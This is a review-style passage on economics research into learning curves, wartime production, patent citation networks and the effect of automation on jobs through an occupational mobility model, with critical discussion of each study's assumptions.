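Battlefield needs determined how many bombers the country bought, but not which plant built them. The contracts gave suppliers little reason to economise, since the government renegotiated payments after seeing the actual costs. Efficient suppliers could still hope for repeat orders, and if they got them, low costs would lead to more output. Lafond and colleagues argue that most manufacturers were working near full capacity, which left officials little room to choose among them.

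Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, gives evidence that officials did favor more productive plants. Among American aircraft plants, those with the most accumulated output by May 1945 had already been more productive sixteen months earlier. The regression in monthly changes removes the effect of a plant's constant advantage over others, but it would not remove the bias if officials favored plants that were improving faster.

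To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted the demand for each aircraft model at each plant from the output of similar aircraft at all other plants. For instance, orders for fighters surged in 1943 when it became clear that bombers needed escorts, which was unrelated to how well any particular fighter plant was run. He found that 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, counting both labour and floor space as inputs.

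This is stronger evidence than the wartime regressions provide that demand can raise productivity, though it covers only aircraft. It does not show that experience was the reason, because current and cumulative output moved so closely together that Ilzetzki could hardly separate their effects. It also cannot confirm the shares in the table, because he compared plants within the same month, which removes any trend common to all of them.

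The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already using their buildings or workers intensively. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity" because a plant with no spare shifts must find better methods to fill a bigger order. These plants seem to have been quicker to switch from nearly handmade production to production lines, and they subcontracted more of the work. A subsidy might therefore achieve less in an industry with idle factories.

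The B-17 plant in Seattle fits this explanation better than it fits Wright's law. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina accounted for the plant's capital and found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, even though experience kept accumulating. The opposite happened with Ford's M-20, and Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's result does not generalise to their data.

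Shipbuilding gives another reason for doubt. Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in hours per Liberty ship, a mass-produced cargo vessel, to learning from experience. The economist Peter Thompson later collected better figures on the shipyards' capital and found that added equipment explained most of the gain. Both studies suggest that a large order can lower costs through pressure or investment. If so, a small subsidy spread over many years might lower costs less than a wartime surge, even if it paid for the same number of units.

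### Where to invest if experience lowers cost

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, assume that experience lowers cost and work out how to divide investment between two technologies that do the same job. They start from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, in which investors spread their money over several assets to reduce risk. Unlike shares, which don't normally become better investments when someone buys them, technologies get cheaper as people buy them. This is a reason to concentrate on one technology, while uncertainty about future costs is a reason to buy both.

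In the model, each technology's cost follows Wright's law, with a random shock added. The buyer needs a fixed total number of units and chooses the mix with the lowest value of

$$\text{expected total cost} + \lambda \times \text{variance of total cost}$$

where $\lambda$ measures the dislike of risk. In ordinary portfolio theory there is one best mix, and it shifts gradually as conditions change. With experience effects there can be two mixes that are each better than anything close to them, one mostly of technology A and the other mostly of technology B. An even split can be worse than either, because neither technology then gets enough production to become cheap.

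In their main example, A and B start at the same cost, with one unit of experience. A has an exponent of $-0.5$ and B has one of $-0.65$, but B's future cost is slightly less certain. When total demand is below about four units, the best mix is mostly A. Just above that level it switches abruptly to mostly B, because there is enough production ahead for B's faster progress to outweigh its greater risk. A government planning for a small market can therefore be right to stay with A, even though B would be better in a larger one. Way and colleagues describe this as a form of lock-in. If the buyer dislikes risk strongly enough, the mix changes smoothly instead.

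The choice can also depend on small differences in the exponents. With demand at two units, the switch to B comes when its exponent reaches about $-0.71$. An estimate of $-0.70$, give or take 0.02, would leave a planner unsure which technology should get about 80% of production. The wartime exponent for labour hours has a standard error of about 0.02 even though it pools 152 series, and a planner will rarely have data that good for one new technology. A small error near the switching point can change which technology gets most of the production, but it does little harm by the model's own measure because the two mixes are almost equally good there.

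The basic model has no exogenous trend and no spillovers between the two technologies. If half of a technology's past cost decline came from an exogenous trend, a planner who attributed all of it to experience would use too steep an exponent. Concentrating on that technology would then appear optimal in the model at a level of demand too low to justify it.

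## Network evidence: patents that build on one another and workers who change jobs

Way and colleagues' basic model omits spillovers between technologies, but inventors in one field often use knowledge from another. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) used patents to measure how much each field depends on others and tested whether these dependencies help forecast patenting.

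### Which fields draw on which

A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on or that limit what it can claim. Pichler and colleagues sorted 9.83 million American patents from 1836 to 2017, with more than 91 million citations, into about 650 fields using the patent office's categories. For each year since 1947, they calculated $W_{ij}$, the share of field $i$'s citations that go to field $j$. If 10% of the citations in battery patents went to chemistry, the link from batteries to chemistry would have a weight of 0.1. A field's citations to itself count too.

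Fields that cite fast-growing fields tend to grow fast themselves, and the pattern has become stronger over time. To check that this was not chance, the team pointed each field's links at random other fields 1,000 times, and the correlation stayed close to zero. Patents that belong to several fields could also produce the correlation, because the average patent belongs to about four and a burst of such patents raises the count in all of them. When the team used an older system that gives each patent one main class, the correlation was noisier but still strongly positive.

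In their model, new knowledge in a field depends on its research effort $R_i$ and on the stock of knowledge $K_j$ in every field it draws on:

$$\dot K_i = \theta_i\, R_i^{\alpha} \prod_j K_j^{\,\beta W_{ij}}$$

Here $\dot K_i$ is new knowledge per year and $\theta_i$ reflects how easy the field is to advance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly new knowledge responds to research and to existing knowledge. Suppose research grows at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ and the stock of knowledge settles down to a steady growth rate $g_i$. New knowledge must then grow as fast as the stock, and taking growth rates on both sides gives

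$$g_i = \alpha\lambda_i + \beta \sum_j W_{ij}\, g_j$$

In an example with two fields, each makes half its citations to itself and half to the other, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. Research grows by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second. Without the link between them, knowledge would grow at the same rates as research. With it, knowledge grows by 2.75% in the first field, which draws on a faster-growing one, and 4.25% in the second, which draws on a slower-growing one. If research growth in the first field doubles to 4%, knowledge growth in the second rises from 4.25% to 4.75%, even though its own research still grows by 5%.

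Pichler and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from the growth of yearly patent counts because the stock of past patents, like cumulative production, grows too smoothly to be informative. They get 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten. These values imply very large spillovers. A policy that added one percentage point to $\alpha\lambda_i$ in every field would raise growth by $1/(1-0.85) \approx 6.7$ points with the lower value and by 16.7 points with the higher.

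The estimate of $\beta$ may be too high. The main equation does not control for years in which patenting rises everywhere, for instance because the law becomes more generous. In such years every field grows along with the fields it cites, even if no knowledge passes between them, and this pushes $\beta$ towards one.

### Forecasts with and without the network

Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2002 and predicted each field's patents for 2003 to 2017, the same kind of hindcasting that Farmer and Lafond used for costs. They compared its forecasts with those of standard ARIMA models, which use only each field's own past. The simplest ARIMA model is the random walk with drift.

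The gain is the percentage error of the ARIMA forecast minus that of the network forecast. Suppose a field receives 1,000 patents, and ARIMA predicts 1,600 while the network model predicts 1,400. The errors are 60% and 40%, so the gain is 20 percentage points.

| | Other fields' future growth known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a positive average gain | 86% | 63% |
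| Fields with a statistically significant gain | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a statistically significant loss | 6% | 18% |

The forecasts in the first column use the actual growth of the other fields after 2002, so no planner could have made them in advance. They test whether linked fields grow together. The gain was only about 3 points for 2003 but peaked at 63 in 2009, so the links matter more over several years. However, a boom in demand for electronics would also make related fields grow together, even if none of them learned from the others.

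A planner could make the forecasts in the second column, but their advantage may not come from the network. Pichler and colleagues calculate a field's own contribution, $\alpha\lambda_i$, by subtracting the growth attributed to citation links from the field's average past growth. To forecast, they add that growth back. If citation shares never changed and they added back the full amount, the forecast would equal the field's average past growth, which anyone can calculate without a network. The 20-point advantage must therefore come from changes in the citation shares, from a limit on how many links an influence can travel along, or from ARIMA models that do worse than a plain average.

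The average may also depend on a few fields. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount, so a few ARIMA forecasts that were far too high could account for much of the gain. All the forecasts also start from 2002, whereas Farmer and Lafond tested theirs from many dates.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want to help one field must also consider the fields around it. In their one-year estimates, five fields would gain more from extra research in other fields than from their own. All five, including multipurpose hand tools, rely heavily on patents in diagnosis and surgery. It seems doubtful, though, that funding surgical research would improve multi-tools. The study has nothing comparable to the wartime orders, so it cannot show whether extra research in one field causes growth in another.

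### What patents can and cannot measure

The fields themselves depend on hindsight, because officials create, split and abolish patent classes as technology changes and then move old patents to fit. Lafond and Kim (2017) studied this process in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, which covers the older American system of nearly 500 main classes. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40% are now in a different main class. The nanotechnology class, for example, dates from 2004 but contains a patent from 1975.

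Sorting old patents into today's classes can distort long comparisons. Historical records show that the number of classes grew in a nearly straight line, by about 2.4 a year. But when all past patents are sorted into today's classes, most classes seem to date from the nineteenth century, with fewer and fewer new ones since. Pichler and colleagues used a newer system, which officials announced only in October 2010. Someone forecasting in 2002 would have had different classes, and so a different network. The team acknowledges that it treats the fields as given and doesn't model the emergence of new ones.

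Lafond and Kim also found that reclassified patents tend to receive more citations than others, so a change of class may be a sign of importance. But citations take years to accumulate. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017) looked for a way to identify important patents sooner. They started from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A patent scores highly if other high-scoring patents cite it, and a citation counts for less if the citing patent also cites many others. They then compared each patent's score with those of the 15,000 patents closest to it in date, which removes the advantage of age.

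They tested the measure on patents that experts had picked as historically significant, including the toothbrush and the Game Boy. One year after a patent was granted, its rank under the adjusted measure was on average 1.6 times the best rank from any of four methods, compared with 20.8 times for unadjusted PageRank. The advantage disappeared after about twelve years.

This shows that the measure ranks known successes highly, but not how many other highly ranked patents came to nothing. One of the tests counts a success as found if it ranks in the top 0.5%, which is about 31,000 of the network's 6.2 million patents.

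Citations are also an imperfect record of who learned from whom, because applicants sometimes leave out earlier patents for strategic reasons. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, therefore compared the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021. They treat two of their 128 sectors as close if the sectors' abstracts share words that are uncommon elsewhere. When text-based and citation-based links are in the same regression, both help to explain a sector's patenting, so each seems to capture something the other misses. However, similar wording cannot show which sector drew on the other.

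When citations are the only links counted, a 1% rise in patenting by linked sectors is associated with a rise of about 0.12% in a sector's own patenting. This estimate is not directly comparable with $\beta$, because it concerns levels of patenting and holds the sector's own past knowledge constant. But it is far smaller than $\beta$, and it comes from a regression that does account for years when patenting rises everywhere. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues estimate effects without testing forecasts, so their study cannot confirm the gains in the table.

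Even a good forecast of patenting gives little information about how fast a product will improve or get cheaper. Since 1980, American courts have widened what inventors can patent, and Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that this encouraged applications for low-quality inventions. According to Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), reliable direct measurements of performance exist for more than 30 technologies, but those technologies cover less than 15% of American patents, and hardly any such measurements exist for software or clinical medicine. Mariani and colleagues do cite a study in which fields with more central patents also improved faster. Pichler and colleagues leave the connection between patenting and falling costs to later research.

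### How workers move between occupations

Occupations depend on one another too, because people who lose one kind of job compete for others. In *Occupational mobility and automation*, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021) modelled this competition using American job changes from 2010 to 2017. They built an occupational mobility network of 464 occupations, in which each link gives the probability that workers move from one occupation to another. The model also uses the probability that a worker who changes jobs stays in the same occupation. An earlier version of the study, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), sets this at 55% for every occupation.

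The simulation runs in steps of nearly seven weeks. Each occupation has a target number of jobs, which includes both filled posts and vacancies. With the parameter values from the earlier version, four things happen in each step:

1. Employers lay off 1.6% of workers at random. If an occupation has more jobs than its target, they lay off further workers to close about 16% of the gap.
2. Employers open new vacancies equal to 1.2% of employment. If an occupation is below its target, they open more, again for about 16% of the gap.
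3. Each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy.
4. Employers pick one applicant at random for each vacancy. A vacancy that nobody applied for stays open.

The network matters in the third step. The probability that a worker from occupation $i$ applies to occupation $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_l A_{il}\,v_l}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link and $v_j$ the number of vacancies. Suppose a worker's link to her own occupation is 0.55 and her link to another is 0.05. She is equally likely to apply to either if the other occupation has eleven times as many vacancies. Workers can therefore crowd into a few occupations while vacancies elsewhere get no applicants.

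Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose the parameters so that unemployment and vacancies in the model moved together as they did in the United States between 2007 and 2018. They compared the real network with an imaginary one in which anyone can move to any occupation equally easily. Even without automation, unemployment in the model settles at 5.3% with the real network and 4.1% with the imaginary one, so limits on mobility raise it by 29%.

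### An automation shock

For the main scenario, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates from *The Future of Employment* (2017). Frey and Osborne asked experts whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, then used the answers to train an algorithm that rated 702 occupations. They estimated that about half of American jobs were at risk of some automation.

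A rating of 0.72 means a 72% probability that automating the occupation is technically possible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat this as the share of the occupation's hours that machines will take over. They shorten everyone's working week so that the total number of jobs stays the same. If the average rating across all workers were 0.5, an occupation rated 0.72 would keep $0.28/0.5$, or 56%, of its jobs, while one rated 0.1 would grow by 80%. The shift follows an S-curve over 30 years, with most of the change happening within about ten years.

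With the real network, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then falls back. In the imaginary labour market without limits on mobility, it rises only from 4.1% to 4.7%. The network thus more than doubles the increase, although the total number of jobs never falls. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks without work) rises from 2.1% to 2.6% with the real network and hardly changes in the imaginary market.

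The outcome for an occupation depends on its neighbours as well as on its own rating. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides are both rated about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides. It also falls among statistical technicians, even though they are rated above 0.6, because they can easily move into occupations that are growing. Childcare workers are rated below 0.2, but their long-term unemployment rises because many people who lose other jobs can apply to work in childcare.

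These are changes relative to each occupation's starting point, so they do not show that childcare workers end up with the higher rate. The result also depends partly on the fourth step, in which employers choose at random, so an experienced childcare worker has no advantage over an applicant who has never looked after a child. If real employers prefer experience, the model overstates the threat to people already in the occupation.

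### Results and assumptions

The simulation can show how a given shift in demand spreads through the network, but its results depend heavily on the assumed size and speed of that shift. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also tried scores by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock for how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. These scores are similar across most occupations, so few jobs shift from one occupation to another, and total unemployment does not noticeably change. The network tends to harm low-wage occupations more than high-wage ones when the simulation uses Frey and Osborne's ratings, but its effect has no significant relation to wages with the machine-learning scores.

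The team also assumes that the number of jobs stays constant. When they let total demand for labour fall, automation displaces more workers in every occupation.

The links between occupations also stay fixed throughout the shock. They record moves from a period when the economy was mostly recovering, and people might make different moves if their old occupation were disappearing. Retraining could also make new moves possible. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues added links from occupations where long-term unemployment was rising to occupations with similar tasks where it was falling, the damage was smaller.

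In the model, wages do not adjust, and workers can take a job anywhere in the country. In reality, employers who get no applicants might raise pay, which would attract workers and reduce unemployment. In crowded occupations, some of the harm might be lower pay instead of unemployment. But limits on moving house would increase unemployment, so it is hard to say whether the model's unemployment figures are too high or too low.

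The match with past unemployment and vacancies is a weak test because the team chose the parameters to produce it. Setting the parameters a different way changed the exact figures but not the overall pattern. The team did not check the forecasts for individual occupations against later outcomes. They suggest setting the parameters using changes in employment by occupation during past recessions, and such data could also provide a test.

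Frey and Osborne's ratings predate current AI. If AI now affects different occupations, the model needs new ratings, and its lists of winners and losers will change. Data from 2026 on young workers are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount.

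Neither study tests the model, which does not distinguish workers by age. In the model, extra workers in a shrinking occupation lose their jobs while vacancies still open at the normal rate, whereas French employers seem to have kept their staff and hired fewer young people. The model also assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so it leaves out people looking for a first job.
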